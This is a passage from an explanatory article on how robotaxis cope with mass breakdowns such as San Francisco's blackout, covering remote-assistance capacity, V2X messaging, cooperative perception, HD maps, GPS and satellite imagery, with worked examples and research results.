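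A blackout gives every car the same reason to request help at the same time. Variations in individual cars' requests no longer cancel out, so a large fleet gets no protection from its size. A company won't see the danger in its annual average, because three hours of blackout a year at 300 requests a minute would raise that average from 100 to about 100.07.

Staffing for the peak is possible but expensive. This fleet would need more than 100 agents on duty at all hours, although about 33 could handle an ordinary day. The company would also have to guess how bad the worst peak could be. Koopman asked what would have happened if the cause had been an earthquake, which could close roads, bring down buildings and damage the mobile network that carries the requests.

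Waymo's agents form one pool, so a blackout in San Francisco could also delay help for a car waiting behind a fallen tree in Phoenix, unless the company reserves some agents for other places.

### Sending fewer questions

Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than hiring enough people to answer them all. In a blackout, hundreds of cars send almost the same request, and the answer is nearly always the same. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company can now alert the whole fleet to a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic signals don't need to request help. If this reduced requests in the example from 300 a minute to 50, the 70 agents would have no queue.

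The change also removes a check. During the outage, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and a car that treats such a junction as a four-way stop may drive against an officer's signal. The car should still request confirmation when it detects somebody in the road giving directions, but this depends on it recognising the officer. A fleet-wide message also has to reach the cars and be correct, since a mistake would affect all of them. Even so, removing most of these requests is probably safer than keeping them, because the junction may have changed completely by the time a confirmation arrives several minutes later.

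Waymo has also introduced a form of triage, which puts urgent problems first. This can help a great deal while barely delaying other requests. If 5% of the 300 requests a minute come from cars that are blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, the agents can take those 15 almost immediately. After ten minutes, the newest of the other requests would wait about 4.6 minutes instead of 4.3. It is hard to know which cars are in the way, though. A car's microphones may pick up a siren, but a crew on foot at a fire may make no sound that the software recognises, so somebody has to answer the hotline.

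Waymo says it has trained its hotline staff further and will keep a line open to the city in large emergencies. The longest wait on 20 December was more than 50 minutes, and California's new limit is 30 seconds. The city can test Waymo's claim by calling the line and comparing the wait with that limit.

### July 2026 and the proposals that followed

Waymos blocked traffic in San Francisco again on the Fourth of July. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes the jams as the most notorious of a series of incidents in which the company's cars stalled, ran out of battery or needed a tow.

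A car with a flat battery needs someone to drive out to it, through the same traffic that it is blocking. Neither a fleet-wide message about dark traffic signals nor a larger remote centre can replace that visit. A company therefore needs enough field crews as well as enough remote agents, and a problem that stops many cars at once can overwhelm both. If ten crews each take 45 minutes to reach and move a car, they need about five hours to clear 63 cars, the number Waymo had to retrieve in December.

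On 28 July, Kevin Mullin, who represents the area south of San Francisco in Congress, proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and backing up junctions. San Francisco's transport and public safety officials support the bill, as does the mayor, Daniel Lurie. DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, considers Lurie's support notable because he had promoted Waymo's expansion.

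SFCTA plans to use a federal grant to work out emergency procedures with a neighbouring county, and the supervisors asked Waymo to take part. Axios reports that a drivers' union wants the state to suspend a company's permit after a dangerous encounter with emergency crews. The threat of suspension would give companies a strong reason to pay for spare capacity, but it could also encourage them to move cars out of the way too hastily, which Koopman suspects happened at Cruise.

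San Francisco officials also expect Waymo to obey emergency geofences, which are areas that authorities can tell driverless cars to avoid under California's AB 1777. A geofence works well for a car several streets away, but it is less useful for one that is already inside or that stops at the edge to wait for a remote agent. During the blackout, a Waymo entered an area it was supposed to avoid and encroached on a fire scene, according to Pat Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the city's fire department. A firefighter had to deal with the car in person.

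## What can roads and other vehicles tell the car?

An emergency geofence can keep a self-driving car away from a fire that its own sensors can't yet detect. Road authorities, emergency vehicles and other cars can send many other kinds of information about the road ahead. Vehicle-to-infrastructure communication (V2I) is the exchange of data between vehicles and road equipment or road authorities. Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) is a broader term that also covers messages between vehicles.

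### What the messages contain

A connected traffic signal sends out two messages. One describes the junction's layout, including the position of each lane and stop line and which light applies to which turn. The other gives the signal phase and timing, meaning the current colour of each light and an estimate of when it will change.

Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 40 km/h, 60 metres from the stop line, and the traffic signal transmits a message that the light will stay green for another 4 seconds. The car needs 5.4 seconds to reach the line, so it can start to slow down gently while the light is still green. Many signals adjust to traffic, so the message often gives a range of times. The data are most useful when low sun or a tall lorry hides the light from the cameras. They would not help if a police officer were stopping traffic at a green light, because the signal would still transmit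 "green".

Roadworks can surprise a self-driving car because they combine cones, workers and old lane markings in new ways. Road agencies usually know where their crews are, but they have recorded this information in different formats. The Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx) is a common format for it. According to the Federal Highway Administration's page *Work Zone Mobility and Safety Program*, WZDx is meant to get the data into vehicles for both automated systems and human drivers. AASHTO Journal's *USDOT Upgrades Work Zone Data Exchange* describes two feeds added in version 4.0, one for lane closures and restrictions and one for the traffic equipment in use at the site. The equipment feed can be more current than a construction schedule, because the reported position of an illuminated arrow board changes when a crew moves it. Either feed could lead a car to slow down early or take another street,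 though neither shows it how to steer between the cones.

Emergency vehicles can send alerts too. Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026) describes Safety Cloud, a service from Haas Alert. The company says more than 5,000 US agencies have installed it on emergency vehicles, tow trucks, school buses and snow ploughs, and that its alerts appear on the screens of nearly 3 million cars. If a school bus also transmitted whether its stop arms were out, a Waymo would not have to query a remote agent about them.

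Cars can also warn one another. With the right radio, a car can transmit its position, speed, direction and braking about ten times a second. If a car in front of a lorry brakes hard, a car behind the lorry can then react even though its own cameras can't see the braking.

A robotaxi company can share hazards within its fleet through its own servers, without a common standard. Suppose 500 robotaxis drive at an average of 20 km/h in a city with 2,000 km of streets. They cover 10,000 km an hour, so a robotaxi passes along the average street every 12 minutes. If a fallen tree blocks that street for two hours, about ten robotaxis would normally come across it. The first gets no warning, but the company can use its report to divert the other nine. Robotaxis pass along quiet streets less often, so hazards there go unreported for longer.

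A report also has to describe the hazard itself, because the hazard may move. In 2023, two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup, and the tow truck had driven on between the collisions. A warning that gave only the location of the first collision would not have protected the second car. It would have needed to describe the truck and its load.

### Direct radio and the mobile network

These messages can reach a car in two ways. A direct radio link carries them from a roadside unit or another vehicle to the car, usually over a few hundred metres and within a fraction of a second. It works without mobile coverage, but the sender and the car both need a special radio. The sender can also upload a message through the mobile network to a cloud service, which forwards it to cars in the area. This takes longer and fails where there is no signal, but it works over almost any distance and most of the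 equipment already exists.

Direct radio suits warnings about a car that is about to run a red light, and the mobile network suits notices of a road closure that will last all afternoon. Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, is combining the two at 750 intersections, according to a press release by OmniTrust (2026), which supplies the security software.

In the US, direct messages use radio frequencies near 5.9 GHz. The first technology for them was Dedicated Short-Range Communications (DSRC), which is related to Wi-Fi. Few cars ever had it. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided to open the lower 45 MHz of the 75 MHz band to unlicensed uses, according to the Utah transport department's guide *Practical considerations for deployers of V2X* (2021). The FCC kept the upper 30 MHz for road safety and chose cellular V2X (C-V2X) to replace DSRC there. Despite the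 name, C-V2X has a direct mode that needs no phone mast.

The FCC (2024) justifies the move from DSRC to C-V2X partly by saying that the services once planned for DSRC had not materialised in 20 years. DSRC roadside units must shut down on 14 December 2026, and since February 2025 the FCC has accepted new licence applications only for C-V2X. It also refused to reimburse agencies that had bought DSRC equipment (Fitzgerald and Harper, *US FCC adopts new ITS rules to govern C-V2X deployment*). A city that equipped its junctions with DSRC early must therefore pay again or lose the service.

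According to Shivam's *V2X explained*, Europe has mostly installed DSRC and lets both technologies use the band. A car with only a US-style radio would receive nothing from much of Europe's road equipment.

### How much earlier the warning comes

A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres per second. If its sensors can detect a blocked lane from 250 metres away, it has

250 / 29 ≈ 9 seconds

before it gets there. A notice that arrives 1 km before the blockage gives it

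1,000 / 29 ≈ 34 seconds

or about 26 seconds more.

Nine seconds' warning can be enough to stop. A heavy truck that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop from this speed. That leaves 110 metres, or less than four seconds, for its software to confirm that the lane is blocked, which is tight if the obstacle is unfamiliar. With 34 seconds' warning, the truck can change lanes in an ordinary gap, or take an exit that it would otherwise have passed before its sensors detected anything.

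The delay in the mobile network hardly matters for this kind of notice. If a message takes two seconds to arrive, the truck travels 58 of its 1,000 metres in that time. Direct radio would remove nearly all of that delay, but a transmitter at the blockage may not reach 1 km, so the road authority would need another one further back.

An early notice can also help a car avoid hazards that its software has trouble judging. The Waymo cars in the flooding recall slowed down for flooded lanes on faster roads but could still drive into them. If the road authority had reported such a lane as closed, the car could have taken another route before reaching the water.

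### Using another sensor's view

In cooperative perception, a roadside sensor or another car sends out what it detects, and the receiving car combines this with what its own sensors detect. Suppose a child steps out from between parked vans 8 metres in front of a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h. The car needs about 10 metres to brake to a stop, so it will hit the child. A camera on a lamp post across the street could have detected the child behind the vans a second earlier, when the car was still 19 metres away and could have stopped.

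People's Daily Online's *Chongqing's 'digital roads' serve as training grounds for smarter vehicles* describes a similar arrangement on a test network in south-west China. When a pedestrian stepped onto a crossing, roadside sensors sent data to a cloud service, which commanded an automated car to slow down and give way. A command is riskier than a report of the pedestrian's position, because the car can check a report against its own sensor data before it acts.

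The sender can share raw sensor data, a neural network's intermediate features, or a finished list of objects. Raw data contain the most information but take the most radio capacity. A list is small and requires little change to the receiving car's software. In *CooperDrive* (2026), for example, two Toyota Siennas exchanged their detections by radio, and the planning software simply received extra objects.

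In *How Evaluation Choices Change the Measured Benefit of Cooperative Perception*, Zhao, Tang and Zhang (2026) measured how much shared data improves detection. They used DAIR-V2X, which contains recordings from real junctions where a car and one roadside unit observe the same traffic. Adding the roadside data raised average precision for cars by 7.1 points, from 68.5% to 75.6%. On V2X-Real, which has several vehicles and roadside units, they cite a published gain of 14.6 points, from 21.2% to 35.8%.

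Those gains depend on a partner being near. Within a range of 70 metres, the main car in one part of V2X-Real had no partner in 27% of frames and a roadside unit in only 43%. Zhao and colleagues also cite a measurement from a large corridor where about 6% of vehicles were connected. If ten other vehicles are close enough to communicate, the chance that at least one is connected is then

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

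In the simulation in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can Improve* (2026), the chance would rise to 99.9% if half of all vehicles were connected and shared their detections.

It is plausible that roadside units help most where there are few connected cars, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Zhao and colleagues first found that the benefit of a unit was seventeen times as large when no other connected car was near, but the comparison was unfair because those scenes also contained more distant objects. On a broader set of scenes, they put the difference in relative gains at less than fourfold. Measured in points, one of their models still gained 3.8 from a unit without a connected car nearby and 0.5 with one.

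### What position errors and delays cost

A roadside unit measures a child's position relative to the unit. To use that measurement, the car has to know the exact position and orientation of both the unit and itself. An error in any of these makes the car misplace every object in the message.

The tests count a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true box by enough. They divide the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a box of width w is perfect except for a sideways shift δ, the result is

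overlap = (w − δ) / (w + δ)

If a roadside sensor points half a degree away from its recorded direction, the position it reports for a car 50 metres away is off by 44 centimetres. Strict tests commonly require the overlap between a car's reported and true outlines to be at least 70% of the area the two cover together. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a sideways error of 32 centimetres reduces the overlap to that threshold, so an error of 44 centimetres fails the test.

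*CoMET* (2026) measured the damage on 21 sequences in which a vehicle and a roadside unit both used lidar. The figures for the first two rows follow from the gains it reports:

| Data used | Average precision (overlap of at least 0.7) |
|---|---|
| Car alone | about 62% |
| Car and roadside unit, with the positions available while driving | about 63% |
| The same, with each message's position error corrected | 69.5% |

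Position errors reduced the benefit of the roadside unit from 7.4 points to 1.0. The correction in the last row used the dataset's labels, which a car on the road would not have. But the correction only moved every box in a frame by the same amount, and *CoMET* proposes to estimate that shared error by tracking it over time.

Zhao and colleagues measured their gain of 7.1 points at a threshold of 0.5, which tolerates a sideways shift of 60 centimetres. Some of the roadside data behind that gain may therefore be too imprecise for a planner to judge whether a car fits through a gap. Positions from satellites alone can be much less accurate. The highway simulation assumes errors with a standard deviation of 2 metres. If that figure applies to sideways errors, more than a third of the reports would place a car that is in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane outside it.

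Objects also move while the data is delayed. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in half a second, so the box marking its reported position no longer overlaps the car. *CoopTrack* (2025) simulated this problem by delaying roadside data by half a second. Detection accuracy fell by 15.3%, and a measure of how well the software follows objects over time fell by 31.8%. When the software used each object's past movement to predict where it would be when the data arrived, the losses shrank to 3.8% and 6.8%.

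*CoMET* found that delay did little harm compared with position error. The two results are compatible if the delays, or the corrections for them, were different. Software can largely correct for a known delay because every message includes the time of its measurement, but the message contains no sign that a sensor has slipped on its pole.

### Trials in the United States

In 2015 the US Department of Transportation chose New York City, Tampa and Wyoming for its connected-vehicle pilots. *The Technology That Promises To Make Smart Highways A Reality*, a summary in the car magazine Jalopnik, reports that near misses in which a car closes in on the one ahead fell by 9% in Tampa, where the system warned drivers of these near misses and of queues at the end of an expressway ramp. This doesn't show that crashes fell, and without the number of near misses it is impossible to tell whether the drop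 could be chance.

The magazine also reports that, in later projects, bus drivers in Cleveland reacted 19% faster when the system alerted them to pedestrians on certain crossings. Cloud alerts about road hazards in Connecticut reportedly cut hard braking by 80%. All of these results involve human drivers, who may have been looking elsewhere. An ADS constantly watches in every direction, so a warning about something in plain view would help it less.

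The current federal programme, the V2X Accelerator, has almost $60 million for sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Each site has to prove that its system works before it gets money for the next phase. USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* reports that Texas held its demonstration on 14 July 2026 and Utah on 11 and 12 August, while Arizona's was due later in the year. The Texas and Utah systems gave emergency vehicles a green light, warned of red-light violations and detected pedestrians or other vulnerable road users. In Texas, heavy rain made the signals almost invisible to drivers, but the system kept transmitting their colours.

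This is good evidence that the equipment works in bad weather, but it doesn't show an effect on safety. Both carmakers' own vehicles and cars with add-on radios took part. The programme's next phase requires at least 12 months of operation and evaluation, according to USDOT, so the results can't arrive before the second half of 2027. After that, the sites must keep the equipment running for five years without further federal money.

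The national plan aims for V2X at a quarter of the signalised intersections in the 75 largest metropolitan areas by 2028, as Zhao and colleagues note. Even if the country meets that target, a robotaxi in those areas would still get no V2X data at most signalised intersections.

### China's pilot cities

China has gone further with roadside equipment. In July 2024 the government approved 20 cities for a pilot of what it calls vehicle-road-cloud integration, in which roadside sensors cover a car's blind spots and a cloud platform combines data from the whole area. Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Over 20,000 test licenses for intelligent connected vehicles issued in China* that by July 2026 these cities had installed more than 60,000 devices, which served more than 100,000 vehicles. That is fewer than two vehicles per device, although some vehicles may use hundreds of devices in a day.

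These numbers count only what the cities have built. To judge whether the devices are worth their cost, a city would also need to compare crashes on roads with and without them.

*应用落地不够、车企参与不足、商业模式不清 多重难题掣肘车路云一体化进程*, an article on the Chinese news site 环球网, lists the industry's complaints in its headline: too few practical uses, too little participation by carmakers and no clear business model. Most roads lack equipment, so carmakers have little reason to fit the radios, and because few cars can receive the messages, cities get little from the equipment they have. By August 2026, about 2 million passenger cars in China had C-V2X terminals, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：截至 8 月，国内约 1500 万辆乘用车具备领航驾驶辅助（NOA）功能* (2026). About 16 million had 5G, so the mobile network can already reach eight times as many cars as direct radio.

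The government is still expanding both. In October 2026 an official of the industry ministry said it would install more equipment for direct communication, upgrade traffic signals and look for sustainable business models, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). Carmakers may also be taking more interest. IT之家's *效率提升 300%，长安汽车数实融合无人化测试系统亮相* (2026) reports that, according to the carmaker Changan, 22 companies have joined a scheme to test 21 production models, with roadside equipment covering about 32,000 km.

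### Which robotaxis use the data?

Baidu and Pony AI both operate in Beijing's demonstration zone, where roadside equipment covers 600 square kilometres. Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* reports more than 1,500 vehicles and 70 million km of testing in the zone by October 2026. Chinese robotaxis therefore have access to far more roadside data than American ones. But this doesn't show how much their driving depends on the equipment, and both companies also run services in other cities.

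In the US, Haas Alert told Axios in July 2026 that it was in contact with all the major self-driving companies but had no pilot or deployment to announce. Its chief strategy officer, Brock Aun, says the companies are reluctant to rely on cloud services and prefer sensors built into the car. Waymo (2024), for example, describes cars that detect emergency vehicles and sirens for themselves and respond to hand signals.

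Aun objects that a car with only its own sensors won't detect a hazard until it is "upon it". He has a product to sell, but his argument is sound for a fire three streets away, where no sensor on the car can see the hoses across the road. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) reports that the head of the regulator, NHTSA, was warning about robotaxis at emergency scenes.

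It is reasonable for the companies to avoid building a car that can't drive safely without the cloud. That concern applies less to an alert that only changes the route, because a car that doesn't receive the alert is no worse off than it would be today.

USDOT is still paying for early work on combining connectivity and automation. In 2026 it offered up to $5 million for prototypes that combine them in a carmaker's vehicle.

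### Late, false and missing messages

A work-zone feed is only as accurate as the records behind it. FHWA calls collecting and distributing the information an "ongoing challenge" and has case studies on using smart equipment to supply it. If a crew leaves early and nobody updates the feed, cars take a needless detour. It is more dangerous if the feed shows a lane as open while workers are standing in it.

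A simple precaution is to let a message make the car more careful but never less careful. A car could slow down because a feed reports roadworks, but it should not speed up because the feed reports none. A message that the light is green should not override a camera that detects red. Each message also needs an expiry time, for the same reason that Nissan's shared paths do.

This precaution doesn't protect against someone who sends a false crash report to stop traffic. Such a report could make every connected car on a motorway brake or leave at the next exit. US systems therefore require senders to sign their messages. A trusted authority gives each approved device a certificate, and the device attaches a digital signature that only it can produce. The receiving car checks the signature and rejects the message if anyone has altered it. A certificate can also limit what a device may do, for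 example by allowing fire engines but not private cars to request a green light.

A message with a valid signature can still be false. A roadside sensor that has slipped on its pole or been hacked will sign every wrong position it sends. Cars and road authorities also need misbehaviour checks, which test for claims that are physically impossible or that conflict with other evidence. If a message reports a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead and the car's lidar measures an empty road there, the car can ignore the message and report the sender. The authority can then cancel the sender's certificate.

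Such checks can do more harm than the bad data they are meant to catch. In simulation, Zhao and colleagues corrupted the data from one partner with random noise, which lowered average precision by only 0.7 points because other partners had seen the same objects. Two filters meant to screen out untrustworthy partners lowered it by 13 and 21 points, mostly by suppressing good data from honest ones. A deliberate attack could do more damage than random noise, and on a real road there may be no other partner to contradict a false message. Checks are hardest to apply when a partner reports something the car's own lidar can't detect, such as a child behind a van, and cooperative perception is most valuable in those cases.

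Roadside equipment can also fail when a car most needs it. A roadside unit at a junction usually draws power from the same supply as the traffic lights, so a blackout like San Francisco's would shut down both. A passing car cannot tell a junction whose unit has lost power from one that never had a unit.

With a backup battery, a unit could report that the lights are out, and cars could treat the junction as a four-way stop without asking anyone. If a unit draws 20 watts, six hours of operation takes 120 watt-hours, about as much as two laptop batteries hold. The city or the electricity company could also send a list of dark junctions through the mobile network. But the network's masts run on batteries too when the power fails, and some would stop working during a long outage.

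## What can maps and satellites add?

A self-driving car stores its map on board, so it still has the map when a blackout shuts down traffic signals and phone masts. Positioning satellites also keep working. Both can help a car in a place it has never driven through, but a stored map or aerial picture shows the road as it was on an earlier day.

### What an HD map contains

A high-definition (HD) map is accurate to centimetres or decimetres. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* (2026) lists the usual contents: lane boundaries and centrelines, road markings, signs, poles and the positions of traffic lights. Waymo (2020) also includes speed limits. The most detailed maps record which lanes each lane leads into and which signal applies to it. The map in a navigation app, which engineers call a standard-definition (SD) map, contains little more than a line for each road.

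If a power cut turns off the signals at a junction, an HD map still shows that the junction has signals, so the car can treat it as a four-way stop. A map can let a car slow down for a sharp bend before its sensors can detect it. Maps also help software predict how other road users will move. *Towards Collaborative Joint Perception and Prediction* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that these predictions are better with a carefully checked HD map than with a map the car builds as it drives, or with no map.

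The more parts of the software use the map, the more damage a map error can do. *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* (2026) warns that a defect can spread from one part to the next until the whole system fails. In the 2023 Cruise crash, a mislabelled lane edge contributed to the car driving on with a woman underneath it.

### Locating the car and noticing changes

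The car must know its position on the map to use it. The software starts with a rough estimate, then shifts and turns the map until the mapped features line up with those the sensors detect. Suppose the estimate puts the car in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, 1.75 metres from the left-hand line, but the cameras measure only 0.9 metres. The car is 85 centimetres further left than estimated. A lane line looks the same throughout its length, so the software needs poles, signs or stop lines to work out how far along the road the car is.

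Waymo uses this method because GPS signals can weaken. *SegLocNet* (2025) does the same with either an HD map or OpenStreetMap, a free SD map. It takes only roads and buildings from OpenStreetMap, because other details may be out of date.

The differences that remain after this matching can reveal roadworks. If 17 of 20 features fit to within 10 centimetres and the other three, all lane lines, are 1.2 metres off, somebody has probably moved the lines. Cones nearby would make that almost certain. But if a crew shifts every lane line by 1.2 metres, software that matches only lane lines could misjudge the car's position instead of detecting the change. Matching buildings and poles as well helps prevent this mistake.

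A missing line is weaker evidence, since a parked lorry can hide it. If each car had a separate one-in-ten chance of finding the line hidden, three cars in a row would miss it only once in a thousand times, but a lorry parked all afternoon would hide it from all three.

Waymo's cars have long reported such changes automatically. Waymo (2016) describes a mapping team that checks the reports, updates the map and shares it with the fleet. Researchers are now trying to automate more of this crowd-sourced mapping. *RTMap* (2025) is a single system that locates the car, detects changes and updates the map from many cars' drives. *CleanMAP* (2025) merges shifted and newly painted lane lines into an existing map.

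Ordinary production cars can also help build maps. *B²F-Map* (2026) gives them an SD map with the number and width of the lanes added. If a road has three lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, the lines should be 1.75 and 5.25 metres either side of the centreline. The cars match the lines they detect to these positions, then map the road in more detail. The estimated positions are poor at slip roads and where lanes split or merge.

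Change detection is still unreliable. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls detecting every local change an open problem. *SceneEdited* (2025) reports that researchers have worked mostly on updating lanes and signs, and much less on updating the three-dimensional point cloud that some cars match their lidar scans against.

### Driving with less of a map

Waymo surveys an area before its cars carry passengers there. It argues that mapping permanent features in advance lets a car concentrate on moving objects. Mapping takes a lot of manual work, because people have to mark the road geometry to the centimetre, check it, and keep it current.

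The alternative is online mapping, in which a network maps the lanes from the car's sensor data during the drive. Kodiak, which develops driverless trucks, uses maps to improve performance but can drive by the lane markings when the map is wrong. The truck then updates its map and shares it with the fleet. Low-resolution maps make this easier. Kodiak argues that a robotaxi with an outdated map can get stuck without much harm because it is fairly easy to rescue, while a truck on a motorway has to get through the roadworks. The argument is strong for trucks, but San Francisco's experience with 63 stuck robotaxis suggests that robotaxis are harder to rescue when many are stuck at once.

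Tesla is the best-known advocate of driving without HD maps. The main attraction of this approach is that no company needs to survey a road before a car can attempt it. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026* describes a 2,732-mile trip across the US in early 2026 on which the driver of a Tesla never touched the wheel or pedals. One trip is weak evidence of safety, and the driver was there to take over. A car that needed its driver once every 900 miles on average would still complete the trip without help about one time in 20, and people publicise the trips that succeed.

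Academic tests suggest that online mapping is much harder on new streets. A predicted line counts as correct if its average distance from the real one is below a threshold. The score, mean average precision (mAP), averages the results for thresholds of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres and for several kinds of map element. *AerialFusionMapNet* (Lengerer, Pechinger and colleagues, 2026) reports that MapTracker, a strong camera-only method, scores 71.4 on the usual version of nuScenes, where many test streets also appear in the training data, but 40.3 when the streets don't overlap.

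These are research models rather than Tesla's or Kodiak's software, and Waymo's cars also have to use their sensors to get through roadworks that aren't on the map. Still, a 31-point drop makes it hard to argue that a camera-only map is already as good as a surveyed one. A well-designed car would use a good map when it has one and be able to drive slowly without it.

### Positioning by satellite

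GPS and similar systems measure distance by time. Each satellite transmits its position and the time, and the receiver calculates how far the signal has travelled. If the receiver is at x and satellite i is at s_i, the measured distance is

ρ_i = |x − s_i| + c·b

where c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and b is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An error of 10 billionths of a second is equivalent to 3 metres.

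Atmospheric delays and small errors in the satellites' clocks and reported orbits typically leave an ordinary receiver a few metres off, even under an open sky. Correction signals remove most of this error. A base station at a known location compares its measured distances to the satellites with the true ones and sends out the differences. A car within a few tens of kilometres has almost the same errors, so it can subtract them. The most precise version, real-time kinematic positioning, also tracks the signal's carrier wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres. In good conditions it is accurate to a few centimetres.

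A car that is 2.1 metres wide, including its mirrors, has 70 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane. Steering and map errors use up some of that space, so the car's measured sideways position should be accurate to within about 20 or 30 centimetres. A good corrected GPS position is accurate enough, but uncorrected GPS can't reliably show which lane the car is in.

Tall buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others. If a signal bounces off a tower and travels 20 metres further, the measured distance to the satellite is 20 metres too long. The correction can't fix this, because the base station doesn't receive the same reflection. Jamming is a threat everywhere, because the signals are so weak when they reach the ground that a small transmitter can drown them out. One jammer could affect every car in the area at once. A more sophisticated attacker can send false signals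 that shift a car's calculated position.

Motion sensors and wheel rotation can track the car's position through a short gap. If their error grows by 1% of the distance travelled, it reaches 30 centimetres after 30 metres, so the car soon needs another reference. In a city centre, it usually uses the HD map.

### Satellite links as a backup

Satellites can also carry messages, and carmakers have experimented with this. Toyota showed a research car with a flat satellite antenna from the US company Kymeta in 2016, and the Chinese carmaker Geely began launching its own satellites in 2022. Neither project demonstrated that a stranded robotaxi could get remote help by satellite. When US operators told Senator Markey what their vehicles do after losing the connection, they described pulling over or stopping, not switching to a satellite.

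Delay would not rule out using satellites to connect a car to a remote adviser. A signal to a satellite 550 kilometres up and back travels 1,100 kilometres, which takes less than 4 milliseconds. Through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, it takes about 240 milliseconds, close to Waymo's total one-way delay to the Philippines. Network equipment adds to both figures, but a person needs several seconds to give advice anyway.

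Capacity is a bigger problem. If 300 cars in one city each sent 3 megabits of video a second, the satellites overhead would have to carry 900 megabits a second. The cars could reduce the load by sending still pictures instead. The antenna also needs a clear view of the sky, which it lacks in a covered car park and may lack between tall buildings. A satellite backup would probably suit a truck on a remote motorway better than a robotaxi downtown.

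### Drawing lanes from above

A parked lorry can hide a lane line from every sensor on a car, but an earlier satellite image may show it. *SatMap* (Mazumder and Flohr, 2026) combines satellite and camera images. The software projects features from six cameras onto a grid of 75-centimetre cells that represents the road from above. A separate network extracts features from the part of the satellite image around the car, and another merges them with the camera features. A decoder then draws the lane lines, road edges and pedestrian crossings.

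Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ReSMap*, also want the pictures to help when cameras fail. At each point x of the grid, their software calculates a confidence r for each source and takes a weighted average of the features F:

F(x) = (r_cam·F_cam + r_sat·F_sat) / (r_cam + r_sat)

*A Unified Benchmark for Aerial-Enhanced Autonomous Driving* (Lengerer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder test. Its dataset, KITScenes Aerial, uses official aerial photographs of German roads and has 53 kinds of map element, including signs and traffic lights, instead of the usual three.

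| Method or dataset | Test | Cameras only (mAP) | With pictures from above (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatMap | nuScenes, mostly familiar streets | 50.3 | 67.8 |
| AerialFusionMapNet | nuScenes, new streets | 40.3 | 54.7 |
| ReSMap | nuScenes, new streets | 40.3 | 54.9 |
| ReSMap | Argoverse 2, new streets, pictures from other years | 71.3 | 75.8 |
| KITScenes Aerial | 53 kinds of element, area of 60 by 30 metres | 13.6 | 18.0 |
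| KITScenes Aerial | The same, area of 100 by 50 metres | 6.2 | 14.3 |

SatMap's gain is the hardest to interpret because its test streets overlap with its training streets. The overhead image of a shared street is the same file in both sets, so a network can memorise it. *AerialFusionMapNet* measured this effect on its own method, which scored 87.2 in areas covered by the training data and 54.0 outside them.

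The gains of more than 14 points on new streets are better evidence, but the pictures in those two tests were carefully aligned with the recordings. Kim and colleagues used present-day Google Maps pictures without that extra alignment for Argoverse 2, another public set of driving recordings, made several years apart from the pictures. The gain was 4.5 points, but less than one point for lane dividers. The time gap and less accurate placement may explain the smaller gain, although the two sets of recordings also differ in other ways.

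On KITScenes Aerial, the aerial images helped most at longer range, where they more than doubled the score. With them, the score for road markings rose from 17.1 to 27.3, while the score for traffic signs, which are hard to see from above, fell from 5.9 to 4.6.

### When the cameras fail

Kim and colleagues blacked out all six cameras in the nuScenes test. The score of a ReSMap version that uses only the current moment fell from 47.3 to 40.1, which is almost what MapTracker scores with working cameras. The average weight of the camera features in the formula fell only from 60% to roughly 38%, so the software did not fully detect the failure. A car without working cameras would have a usable picture of the lanes but no camera images of pedestrians, so the lane information could at most help it pull over.

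Rain is a more common problem, and satellite pictures helped less with it. Mazumder and Flohr's network outperformed MapTR, a camera-only method, by 19.7 points in cloudy weather but only 3.4 in rain. They explain that the network uses the satellite picture as context for the camera features, so the picture can't fully make up for blurred features.

All of these methods need the car's accurate position to cut out the right part of the picture. When Kim and colleagues shifted or rotated a random fifth of the pictures, typically by about 1 metre and 5 degrees, the score fell by 3 points. If the misplaced fifth caused the whole loss, a car with such errors all the time would lose about 15 points, as much as the pictures had added. This estimate is rough because mAP isn't a simple average over pictures. *AerialFusionMapNet* tolerated an extra shift of 0.2 metres and remained competitive up to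 about 0.6 metres.

A car whose GPS has failed could try to find its position by matching its camera view to an aerial picture. In the test by Lengerer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, this method was off by an average of 4.56 metres, more than the width of a lane.

### Pixels and dates

The sharpest commercial satellite pictures have pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a 3.5-metre lane is nearly 12 pixels across. That is enough to count lanes and see where they bend. But a one-pixel error takes up the car's entire margin of 20 to 30 centimetres. The mapping scores don't reflect this problem, because a line 40 centimetres off counts as correct even at the strictest threshold. The car should therefore use the picture to anticipate the lanes and its own sensors to steer between them.

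Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites. On KITScenes Aerial, reducing the pixel size from 20 to 8 centimetres raised the score from 18.0 to 24.5. But in the larger area, a separate score for how well the software connected the lanes fell from 36.5 to 22.4.

Age is harder to fix. Suppose a city gets new pictures once a year and a crew closes a lane for two weeks. The chance that the pictures show the closure is

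14 / 365 ≈ 4%

If pictures taken about once a year show a lane closure, they will keep showing it for most of the following year, after the crew has gone. These pictures are useful for spotting a new junction or a permanently widened road, but to learn about a lane closure, a car needs a report from another car or a work-zone feed. Some satellites photograph most of the world's land every day, but their pixels are about 3 metres wide, almost as wide as a lane, and clouds can still block the view.

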